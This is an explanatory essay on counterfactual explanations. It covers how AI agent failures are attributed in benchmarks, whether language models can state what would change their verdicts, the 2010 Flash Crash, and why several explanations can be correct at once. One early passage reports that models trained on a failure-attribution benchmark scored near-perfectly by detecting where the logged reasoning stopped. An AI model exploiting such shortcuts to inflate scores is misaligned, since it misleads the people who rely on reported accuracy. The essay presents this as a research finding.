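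All these scores depend on a known right answer, which in most of the tests was a human annotator's judgment. Even experts often disagree about which step was at fault. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor from 2026, avoids this problem by creating its own failures. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects one error there, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known.

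An injected error can leave traces unrelated to why it is an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two text-based systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agents' reasoning. They trained a simple word-counting program to score each step without using the task or the other steps. It picked the faulty step in 95% of runs from one system and 100% from the other. In the second system, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so the last step with any reasoning was nearly always the faulty one.

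Xu and Gao then checked which models were relying on this. Without special training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59% on that system, while models they had trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, and the untrained ones lost at most 9. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise a near-perfect score for a log reader that had mostly learned to detect where the text ran out.

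Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an even simpler rule, always naming the last step, is right 67–96% of the time on the data they examined, without reading anything. They also tried to confirm by replay the decisive steps in 596 failures of customer-service agents, where a decisive step was one that put the customer's goal out of reach, such as a wrong change to a booking. Only 66 of the failures (11%) had one. In the others, the agent had stopped or handed the task to a human while the goal was still attainable. The labels for those cases follow a convention of marking where the agent gave up, more than they identify a decisive step.

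Undecided outcomes are likely to resemble that larger group. The date arrived without any agent in the purchasing firm having done anything that ruled out a renewal, so the logs contain no mistake to find. If the owner asks a model which step was faulty, it will probably still name one, and the forecast of 90 units seems the likeliest choice. She would do better to ask for several changes that might have saved the contract, without using the word "mistake".

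She can then test the suggestions by replay, and this combination looks much stronger than reading alone. Canale and Soulis gave 62 failures to 13 leading models. Proposals from Grok 4.7, which scored highest, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired.

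Popular suggestions were not always the most effective. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but it ranked only eighth at repairing the failures. It often found the step where the others thought the run went wrong, but not the action that would fix it. A model can also change its answer. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same logs a second time, it picked the same step in only 74% of them. This may even help someone who only wants candidates to test, because asking again can produce new ones.

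### Asking the agents

The owner could also ask each agent what would have made it act differently. She can check this answer, unlike an answer about its reasons, by giving the agent the altered facts and seeing what it does.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, a model used a house's floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it would sell for more than $1.5 million. They collected the model's answer for every possible combination of these features, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse its answer. Then they asked the model to change a house's description so that its answer would be the opposite.

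The models usually named a change that worked but was far bigger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer is correct but almost useless, like telling the owner that the contract would have renewed if demand had been a million units. Averaged over three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9% of the time.

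When Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would alter the verdict, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On a task about people's incomes, the share of answers that changed the verdict fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact smallest change more often than before, but still only 14.9% of the time across the three tasks. Unstable verdicts don't explain these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its failed answers failed under every wording.

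An answer of this second kind could cost the owner money. Suppose the compliance agent tells her that it would not have placed the hold if the supplier's certificate had been valid for another 60 days, when it actually required 90. She might persuade the supplier to renew its certificates 60 days before they expire, and next year's contract would still be put on hold.

The owner should put the altered facts to a fresh copy of the agent without access to the earlier conversation, because an agent that can see its earlier prediction may try to be consistent with it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models often failed to give the verdict that their own altered example was supposed to produce. The result depended heavily on whether the model could still see its original verdict and the request for an explanation.

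More recently, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reported more favorable results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit movie reviews and short inference problems until the models' own verdicts changed. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from more capable models, but they also measured whether each edit was the smallest possible, which Kalyvas and colleagues did not test.

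Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the key evidence before making an edit. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the models' verdicts less often. These explanations would have looked better to a reader than the more accurate ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test. One model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model uses the explanation to predict what the first would say about a related case. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study and contained information about the models' behavior that an outside observer could not have supplied. Asking the agents is therefore worthwhile, even though their exact figures need checking.

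But these experiments all concern a single model's verdict on a case it was given. The forecasting agent may be able to identify some of what would have raised its forecast, but it has no special information about the hold or the calendar, so its account of what would have saved the contract deserves no special weight. The owner can ask it what sales figures would have led it to report 100 units, then give those figures to a fresh copy several times to check whether it reports 100.

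## What would have had to differ to prevent the 2010 Flash Crash?

Nobody can re-run the US stock market of May 6, 2010 with one thing changed, as an engineer can with a team of AI agents. In the Flash Crash that afternoon, share prices collapsed and had largely recovered about half an hour later. Thousands of people and programs were trading, and nobody has shown that anyone intended a crash. Regulators and economists have had unusually detailed records, but they still disagree about what would have prevented it.

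### The afternoon of May 6

The crash centered on the *E-mini*, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Someone who owns a lot of shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the contracts gain value for the seller if the market falls. Two US regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote the timeline from the regulators' joint staff report:

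- **2:32 p.m.** On an already volatile day, a mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
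- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes. The E-mini's price steadies and then starts to rise.
- **3:08 p.m.** The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price.

The main share indices were already down by about 4% when they fell another 5–6% in under five minutes. Some individual shares fell much further. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

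Investigators have concentrated on four possible differences, each with its own foil.

| What might have had to differ | Foil |
|---|---|
| How Waddell & Reed sold its contracts | The market absorbs a sale of the same size |
| How high-frequency traders behaved | May 6 goes like the three days before it |
| The links between markets | The sale reaches buyers in other markets |
| One trader's fake orders | The same afternoon, including the sale, without those orders |

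### A sale that ignored the price

Waddell & Reed's program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The regulators compared this with an earlier sale by the same company, which had used manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6. This compares two actual cases, which differed in more than speed, since traders on May 6 were also nervous about bad economic news from Europe.

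Under the 9% rule, the program's own sales could also lead it to sell faster. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 1,800 in the next. If traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 100,000 a minute, the program sells about 9,000 a minute, even though no more people want to own E-minis than before.

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market and had an obvious interest in the answer, disputed the importance of the sale. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) puts the sale at 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The selling program was designed to produce roughly the second figure, so that figure is not evidence that the sale was harmless.

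A better way to judge the sale's effect is to compare the actual fall in price with the fall a sale of that size would normally cause. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, fitted a formula to about 400,000 orders for individual US stocks and scaled it up to the whole market. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. The size of the sale may therefore explain why the price fell at all, but not why it fell by 5% rather than half a percent.

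Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed accounts for some of the difference, and other crashes offer a little support. When George Soros reportedly sold futures very quickly in October 1987, the price fell by 22%, against a predicted 6.27%. In 1929, amid efforts to spread forced sales over several weeks, the market fell by 25%, against a predicted 46.43%. But these are only three events, and markets changed a great deal between them.

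Speed can't fully explain the crash either. Waddell & Reed still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45, and the price recovered while it was selling them, so something must also have changed on the buyers' side.

### Why didn't other traders absorb the sale?

Kirilenko and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders changed their trading pattern while the price was falling. These traders were obvious suspects because their programs buy and sell very rapidly, and 16 accounts normally did about a third of all E-mini trading. The researchers had a record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with the accounts on both sides. For each second, they compared the change in these traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it, then tested whether the relationship was different during the crash. Only one of the many coefficients changed significantly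 while the price was falling, which could easily happen by chance.

So a change in high-frequency traders' behavior poorly explains why the market crashed on May 6 rather than May 5. But their usual behavior could still have made a difference, just as the purchasing firm's monthly reviews did harm only when a contract went to review at the wrong time.

These traders remained willing to hold only small positions. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the smaller market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building positions bought. If the high-frequency traders had been willing to hold ten times as much, they might have absorbed the excess. Kirilenko and colleagues did not test this, and they draw no causal conclusions from their comparison, because holdings and prices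 influence each other.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues were bolder in a 2011 draft than in their later work, concluding that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Whether they made it worse depends on what their actual trading is compared with. Shortly before the trading pause, these traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. The fall might have been smaller if they had kept those contracts, but larger if they had stopped trading at 2:32 and never bought any.

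Most of the excess went to a different group, many of whom were probably *arbitrageurs*. If the E-mini becomes cheap compared with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, an arbitrageur buys E-minis and sells SPY, which in effect connects the seller of E-minis with buyers of SPY. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that these connections broke down, so Waddell & Reed could sell only to buyers who were already in the E-mini market.

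Their evidence is that prices that arbitrage normally keeps together diverged. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) gives the example of the manufacturer 3M, whose share price on one exchange moved away from its price on the others just before it plunged. Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. When the gap between E-minis and SPY was widest, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, and arbitrageurs did not take that profit.

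The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't show that working links would have prevented the crash. Menkveld compares the price gaps to the mild waves that arrive before an earthquake's destructive ones. The mild waves give useful warning of the destructive ones but don't cause them, and the price gaps may likewise have been an early symptom of whatever caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

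A comparison between securities adds some support. The CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* summarizes Ananth Madhavan's finding that how widely trading was scattered across venues helped to explain extreme price movements. This finding is more useful for explaining why some securities fell so much further than others that afternoon, given the same news and the same large sale, than for explaining why there was a crash at all.

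### Did one trader's fake orders matter?

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) describes the new theory of the crash as somewhat surprising, since the matter had seemed settled. The authorities accused Sarao of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He allegedly placed large sell orders above the current price, where they were unlikely to be filled, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

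Someone can be guilty of spoofing without having made any difference to the crash. The government's experts argued that large imbalances between buy and sell orders affect later prices, even when the orders are far from the current price. Kirilenko and colleagues could not check this because their records contained only completed trades, and a spoofer intends to cancel orders before anyone accepts them.

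Aldrich and colleagues used order records timed to the millisecond and found a growing excess of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as the charges against Sarao would suggest. But when they measured the effect of such imbalances over several days, it was tiny or absent. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that he could not have foreseen it.

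This is the most direct test of any of the four explanations, but an average over several days might miss an effect that appears only when a market is already fragile. Aldrich and colleagues similarly acknowledge that nobody could now disprove the possibility that trading programs were looking for signals far from the current price and that those signals helped to drive other traders away.

August 9, 2011, was another tense day, on which the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a path similar to that of May 6, 2010, in the same hour of the afternoon, but there was no flash crash. Heavy message traffic alone is therefore unlikely to have been enough to cause one.

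### Which answers compete?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Waddell & Reed's sale may have done so much damage only because high-frequency traders were willing to hold so little and the links to other markets had failed. If all three were necessary, changing any one of them would have prevented the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think the sale and the unsettled market together are enough to explain it. Sarao's orders could have helped unsettle the market, though, so their case for clearing him depends on the finding that such orders barely moved prices.

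Aldrich and colleagues disagree with the government's experts about that finding. CME Group and the regulators also disagree about whether Waddell & Reed's sale mattered. In both disputes, the two sides have the same foil in mind but give different accounts of what would have happened.

Researchers also dispute why the price stopped falling at 2:45. The usual explanation is that the five-second pause gave traders a moment to reconsider. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't tell which prices were out of date, and returned when they could. Or the delays may have been only a result of the rapid trading. The pause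 and the labels came too close together to tell from their timing which caused the recovery, and it may have needed both.

### Finding a culprit or changing the rules

Regulators started changing the rules while they were still looking for an explanation. On May 20, 2010, two weeks after the crash, the SEC chair announced that the agency was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks. Price bands later replaced these pauses. For most of the trading day, the bands prevent trades in a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

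If Accenture's average price had been $40, the bands would have prevented anyone from selling its shares for less than $38, whatever had started the fall. The SEC also banned placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Many of the one-cent trades were made at these quotes.

Regulators also revised the *circuit breakers* that stop trading in the whole market. In 2010 these required a fall of at least 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading. The first threshold is now a 7% fall, which stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. The indices were down 9–10% at their lowest on May 6, so the new rule would probably have interrupted the plunge, but only after much of the fall had already happened.

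It is harder to judge whether the rules have worked. The bands were severely tested on August 24, 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many funds still fell much further than the shares they held. The pauses may have contributed, because a fund is hard to value when some of the shares it holds aren't trading. A rule that stops extreme prices in one security can therefore weaken the links that Menkveld and Yueshen consider important. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, cites both that day and the Flash Crash as examples of trading problems spreading from one market to another.

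The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, but investors were reacting to the pandemic, so those halts are weak evidence of how the breakers would handle a crash without major news. The absence of another Flash Crash wouldn't prove much either, since nothing else quite like it had happened under the old rules.

Still, rules have an advantage over the search for a culprit because they can guard against more than one trigger. When the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." Prosecuting Sarao may have discouraged other spoofers, and it was justified if spoofing cheats other traders, whether or not spoofing causes crashes. But it could not protect the market from a different trigger. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and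 US share prices briefly plunged again. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions might have set off the fall on May 6. If so, the particular trigger was a sensitive cause, and removing it might only have postponed a crash.

### What the records can't settle

Trading records don't show how a program would have responded to orders that never arrived. Investigators would need the program's code, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outsiders don't have it. Even with the code, nobody could reproduce the human traders' decisions. Aldrich and colleagues instead built a simulation in which the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's orders to slower traders who care what shares are worth. The simulation shows how a large sale could produce a flash crash when traders are nervous, but they accept that other models might fit the data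 too.

The people behind the programs had reasons for much of what they did. Waddell & Reed wanted a hedge, and a high-frequency firm that limits its holdings presumably wants to limit its losses. Neither motive was a reason to cause a crash. Waddell & Reed was itself one of the crash's victims, and INSEAD Knowledge reports an estimate that selling at such low prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

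It would still be worth asking the company why it chose a program that ignored the price, because the trading records can show how fast the program sold but not what the company was trying to achieve by selling that way. If it was worried about not finishing the sale that day, a program with a minimum price might not have suited it, but one with a limit on contracts per minute might have.

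## Is it a defect that several counterfactual explanations are correct?

The owner's lapsed contract has two minimal change sets. One is weekly reviews, and the other is a forecast of at least 100 together with no compliance hold. Two investigators could each report a different set, and both would be right.

One outcome can have several correct counterfactual explanations, which is called *multiplicity*. Whether this is a defect depends on why the explanations differ. It can look like one because someone who asks why a contract lapsed usually expects one answer, and may suspect that an investigator who offers several hasn't finished investigating.

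Correct explanations sometimes differ because they answer different questions. One economist might explain why the US market fell by 5% in the Flash Crash rather than by half a percent, and another might explain why Accenture's shares fell to one cent rather than falling in line with the market. These explanations have different foils, so they don't compete, and naming the foils clears up the confusion.

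The two answers about the contract have the same foil, which is renewal. It is not a defect that both are correct, because the firm's rules allowed the contract to be renewed in two ways. More investigation would not reduce the answers to one.

### What counts as the smallest change?

Computer scientists have usually tried to get a single answer by asking for the smallest change. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to 2014, when Martens and Foster Provost explained why a program had labelled a website as adult content. They looked for words whose absence would have changed the label. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell extended the idea to data such as loan applications. They defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the changes needed for someone to get the result they want.

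In its usual mathematical form, the explanation is the nearest case that gets the better result:

x* = the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = 1

Here x is the actual application, M is the lender's model, 1 means approval, and d measures the distance between two applications. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, report that researchers still widely use this definition. But it doesn't specify how to measure distance.

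Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $60,000, and also anyone who earns at least $44,000 and owes no more than $8,000. It refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. Suppose too that weekly reviews would cost the purchasing firm an extra $4,000 a year, while changing a software setting costs $100.

| Case | What would have had to differ | Number of changes | Size in dollars |
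|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Income of $60,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Loan | Income of $44,000 and debt of $8,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Contract | Weekly reviews | 1 | 4,000 |
| Contract | A renewal threshold of 90 units, and a rule that routine holds don't block renewal | 2 | 200 |

In both cases, the answer with fewer changes costs more. Dollars are not a neutral measure either, because the applicant would have to earn the extra income every year but pay off the debt only once.

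Often the changes have no common unit. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who could have got credit in any of three ways: by having three credit cards instead of five, by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by having both a savings account and a retirement account. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature varies among applicants, but a change that is rare among applicants can still be easy for a particular one. Solon Barocas and colleagues, cited in the same paper, list the belief that data can put all the changes on one scale among the hidden assumptions of such explanations.

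The definition of a minimal change set avoids this problem because it doesn't compare the sizes of sets, so both of the contract's sets qualify. Someone who insists on the fewest changes will keep only the set with the weekly reviews.

Since 2017, researchers have developed many methods for finding counterfactuals, and the methods often disagree. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls this the "disagreement problem" and explains that each method has its own definition of a minimal change, so they can return very different answers for the same person and model. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals.

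Running one method twice can also give two answers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tests a popular method that scores the importance of each feature, and finds that the scores varied substantially between runs, even when the model was highly confident in its prediction. These scores aren't counterfactuals, but the results of any method that relies on random sampling could vary in the same way. If an owner gets one answer on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, she can't assume that the second is another way to save the contract.

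### When several models fit the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 2001 how to tell which of several equally good models is correct when each explains the data differently. Two models can make equally few mistakes overall and still disagree about a particular applicant.

In one experiment in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) trained 24 similarly accurate models on German credit records and considered applicants whom at least half of the models rejected. Each applicant could change their application only up to a fixed total amount. Within that limit, 92.5% of these applicants could get approved by the average model. Only 64.4% could get approved by every model if allowed a different change for each, and only 57.2% could get approved by all 24 with a single change. When the limit was two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method found a single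 change that worked for all 24 models for 99.7% of the applicants.

This is not really multiplicity, because a lender that used one of the 24 models did not use the other 23, and counterfactuals that hold only for those are false of its decision. An outsider who doesn't know which model the lender used has several candidate answers, some or all of which are wrong. The dispute between CME Group and the regulators over Waddell & Reed's sale is similar, since at most one side is right about what would have happened without the sale. The purchasing firm's owner has less of this problem because she can read her firm's rules.

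Several models can matter, though, when someone acts on the explanation later. If the lender replaces its model while the applicant is paying off a debt, the applicant may do everything the lender suggested and still be refused. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the smallest changes with changes that make an application resemble real ones. The realistic changes were larger but more likely to work under a different model. The smallest change often only just qualifies the applicant for approval, so a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision.

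### What should the agents have done?

People can also disagree because they have different ideas of how the work should have gone. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a collection of 289 logs from teams of AI agents. Three experts independently reviewed every log, which took about 346 hours in total. For each step, they recorded whether it had contributed to the failure and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead.

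The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. The disagreement rate between some pairs of experts reached about 60%.

In one of the study's illustrations, an analyst who thinks the agents should have started by searching the web faults the step where they started writing code. Another analyst, who thinks code was a reasonable way to begin, faults a later step. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks, including Who&When, were wrong to assume that each failure has one right answer. A model that names a different but reasonable step gets no credit on such a benchmark.

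MP-Bench instead ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them, and scores a model from 0 to 1 on how well its ranking matches. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. The researchers go too far in inferring that language models only seemed bad at this task because the benchmarks were badly designed. Newer models do much better than older ones on Who&When's original labels, so some of the early failures must have been due to the models themselves.

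The experts' disagreement doesn't show that all of them were right. An expert who flagged a step alone may have noticed something the others missed, or may have made a mistake. A replay could help tell which, because the experts wrote down a better action for every step they flagged. An engineer could insert each action and see whether the task then succeeded, which agreement among the three experts can't establish.

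Some disagreements would remain after any number of replays. Suppose one of the owner's advisers thinks the compliance agent should never leave a routine hold on a contract that is about to expire, while another thinks the hold was fine but reviews should be scheduled around expiry dates. They can agree completely about which changes would have saved the contract and still disagree about what the agents ought to do, which is for the owner to settle.

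### Five types of counterfactual explanation

Two people can even mean different things by "a counterfactual explanation." In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out nine axioms that someone might want a method to satisfy. One requires the method to give at least one explanation in every case, another requires an explanation to cite only features the case actually had, and a third requires that changing the cited features to any other values would have changed the outcome. They prove that no method can satisfy all three, or any of six other combinations of axioms.

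They show that the nine axioms distinguish five types of explanation. Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach if the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Necessary for an outcome in general | The program never chooses the beach unless it is hot. |
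| Necessary in this case | The program chose the mountains for a climber on a mild day. At any other temperature, it would have chosen something else. |
| Enough to prevent an outcome in general | The program never chooses the cinema for a skier when it is freezing. |
| Enough in this case, and always enough | The program chose the cinema for a reader on a freezing day. Hot weather would have changed this, and always rules out the cinema. |
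| Enough in this case, but not always | The reader would have gone to the mountains if they had liked skiing. On a mild day, a skier goes to the cinema. |

Nearly all existing methods produce explanations of the last type. These help an owner understand one contract, but they can mislead her about her others. Suppose another of her contracts lapsed because its forecast was low and its review came too late, though there was no hold on it. A forecast of 140 would have saved that contract, but a contract with a forecast of 140 and a hold can still lapse. Weekly reviews would protect both contracts, as long as contracts always go to review ten days before they expire.

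Wording also affects whether a counterfactual is true. It is true that the contract would have renewed if reviews had been weekly, but false that it would have renewed if reviews had not been monthly, because quarterly reviews would have been no better.

### How people settle on one answer

People usually imagine undoing one or two events rather than listing every change that would have altered an outcome. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people tend to undo events that were abnormal, intentional or controllable, and that timing also matters. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In the version where he drove home by an unusual route, most participants undid that choice, even though the truck's driver had taken drugs.

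An outcome that no one decided may have no abnormal or intentional event in its history. People who look for one anyway may settle on whichever agent did something slightly odd.

Whether people prefer the abnormal cause also depends on how the causes combine. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg showed people animations in which two billiard balls each got past a barrier and a third ball then went through a gate. One barrier usually stopped balls and the other usually let them through. For some participants, both balls had to get past their barriers for the third to reach the gate, while for others either one was enough. In another version, two employees set off a motion detector by entering an office, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants then chose which ball or employee better explained the result.

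| | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the abnormal cause, first experiment (154 people) | 89% | 32% |
| Chose the abnormal cause, second experiment (143 people) | 87% | 33% |

In the second experiment, participants learned which cause a fictional observer named Ben had cited, and used this to guess whether both causes had been needed. If they assumed that Ben chose causes as they did, and that both causes were as likely as not to have been needed, then after he cited the abnormal cause, the probability that both were needed would be 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 73%. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average answer was 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

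A correct but partial explanation can lead to a false belief. Suppose the owner reads in a summary that her contract went to manual review because of the compliance hold, and she thinks holds are unusual. She will probably infer that it would not have gone to review without the hold. In fact the low forecast would have sent it there anyway. She could avoid the mistake if the summary also showed that either factor was enough on its own.

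People also assign more responsibility to group members whose actions could have changed the result. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people to rate how responsible one player, A, was for each team's result in a game where every player passed or failed a task. The average rating was 48 out of 100 when two other players' results would have had to change before A's could matter, 58 when one other player's would have had to, and 82 or 90 when changing A's result alone would have changed the team's.

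A's role in the team mattered as well. In each of two pairs of situations, A was equally far from being able to change the result, but the team depended on A more in one situation than in the other. A's rating rose with that dependence, from 31 to 54 in the first pair and from 25 to 66 in the second. A model that combined both factors correlated with people's ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for distance alone.

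The two factors sometimes conflict. When four players all failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed all four to pass than if any one pass would have been enough. Yet A could have saved the team single-handedly only in the second case. The owner could make the same mistake by focusing on the agent with the most important role when changing that agent's action alone would not have helped.

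People's judgments take some account of how many counterfactuals there are. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that people blamed a player more if there were more ways in which that player's result could have become decisive. In one game, a team needed C and D to pass, along with at least one of A and B, and all four failed. A's result would have mattered only if both C and D had passed. C's result would have mattered only if D had passed along with either A or B. Both cases require two changes, but people blamed C more, since there were two ways to make C decisive and only one for A.

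These experiments used small games with clear rules, and Lagnado and colleagues expect people to differ more when the causes are complicated. But the experiments suggest that an investigator who picks one answer by instinct will tend to choose a factor that is odd, important or decisive by itself. For the lapsed contract, that factor would probably be the move to monthly reviews, and the owner would not hear about the forecast or the hold.

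### Is there a definite answer to find?

If nothing about the contract singles out one of the correct answers, one might conclude that the owner hasn't asked a definite question. Whoever answers her has to prefer one change to another, and from that preference she learns about the investigator rather than the contract.

The full list of correct explanations is definite. Once the owner has chosen her foil and the factors to consider, the firm's rules determine the minimal change sets. Adding "a higher forecast alone" to the list would be an error, and reporting only the weekly reviews would leave the list incomplete. Every explanation on the list is correct, so it would be a mistake to ask which one is the real explanation.

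This reply doesn't depend on how we measure the size of a change, because a different measure only reorders the list of explanations. When several models fit the same data, there is still a correct list, though an outsider may not know what it is.

The reply is weaker when people disagree about what the agents should have done. An inflated forecast of 100 would have helped save the contract as surely as an honest one, but the owner would presumably not want it on her list. The list is definite only once someone decides which alternatives to allow. Two people who allow different alternatives can still check each other's lists, so an investigation has plenty left to find.

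A list of correct counterfactual explanations can be definite but too long to be useful. Suppose a firm drops a supplier if at least 16 of its 30 agents give it a low score, and all 30 do. The firm would have kept the supplier if any 15 of them had not given it a low score. There are 155,117,520 different groups of 15, and the firm's owner would need almost five years to read them all at one per second without a break.

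In this case nobody has to read the list, because "any 15 of the 30" describes it completely. Other long lists shrink similarly. In the beach example, Amgoud and Cooper count eight things that would always have prevented a trip. Two are mild weather and freezing weather. The other six add nothing, because they are full descriptions of particular days, each of which includes mild or freezing weather. If a loan depends on income, there may be infinitely many incomes that would have led to approval, but "at least $60,000" covers them.

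The reply fails in practice when no short description covers all the correct counterfactuals. Suppose the forecasting agent is a language model that read 40 pages of sales reports. Thousands of small changes in wording, with nothing obvious in common, might have raised its forecast to 100. Which changes would have done so is a matter of fact, at least as a matter of probability, but no one could find them all, and the owner couldn't use them if they did. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that finding even one counterfactual can be computationally very hard when the rules are complicated. In such cases the owner needs a selection of counterfactuals, and the existence of a complete list gives her no way to choose them.

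### Choosing what to show the owner

One remedy is to show a few different answers. *DCFO* (2025), which describes a method for explaining why a program treats some data as unusual, points out that many nearly identical counterfactuals add nothing. Its method accepts another answer only from a part of the data that hasn't yet supplied one. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recommends combining several methods for a more varied set. For the contract, a varied set would include weekly reviews and the two software changes, rather than weekly reviews and twice-weekly reviews. This works well if the investigator doesn't know what the owner can afford. But a sample doesn't show how much is missing, and it may leave out the option she would have liked best.

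Every investigator who correctly uses a fixed measure of cost will get the same answer. Outsiders can also use the measure to check whether someone has deliberately reported a worse answer. But it may leave out something important. In the table above, the two software changes cost only $200, but with them the firm would keep renewing contracts while its compliance agent was still looking into the supplier. A single bad supplier could easily cost more than the $4,000 for weekly reviews. The lower threshold would also not help the next contract with a forecast of 89.

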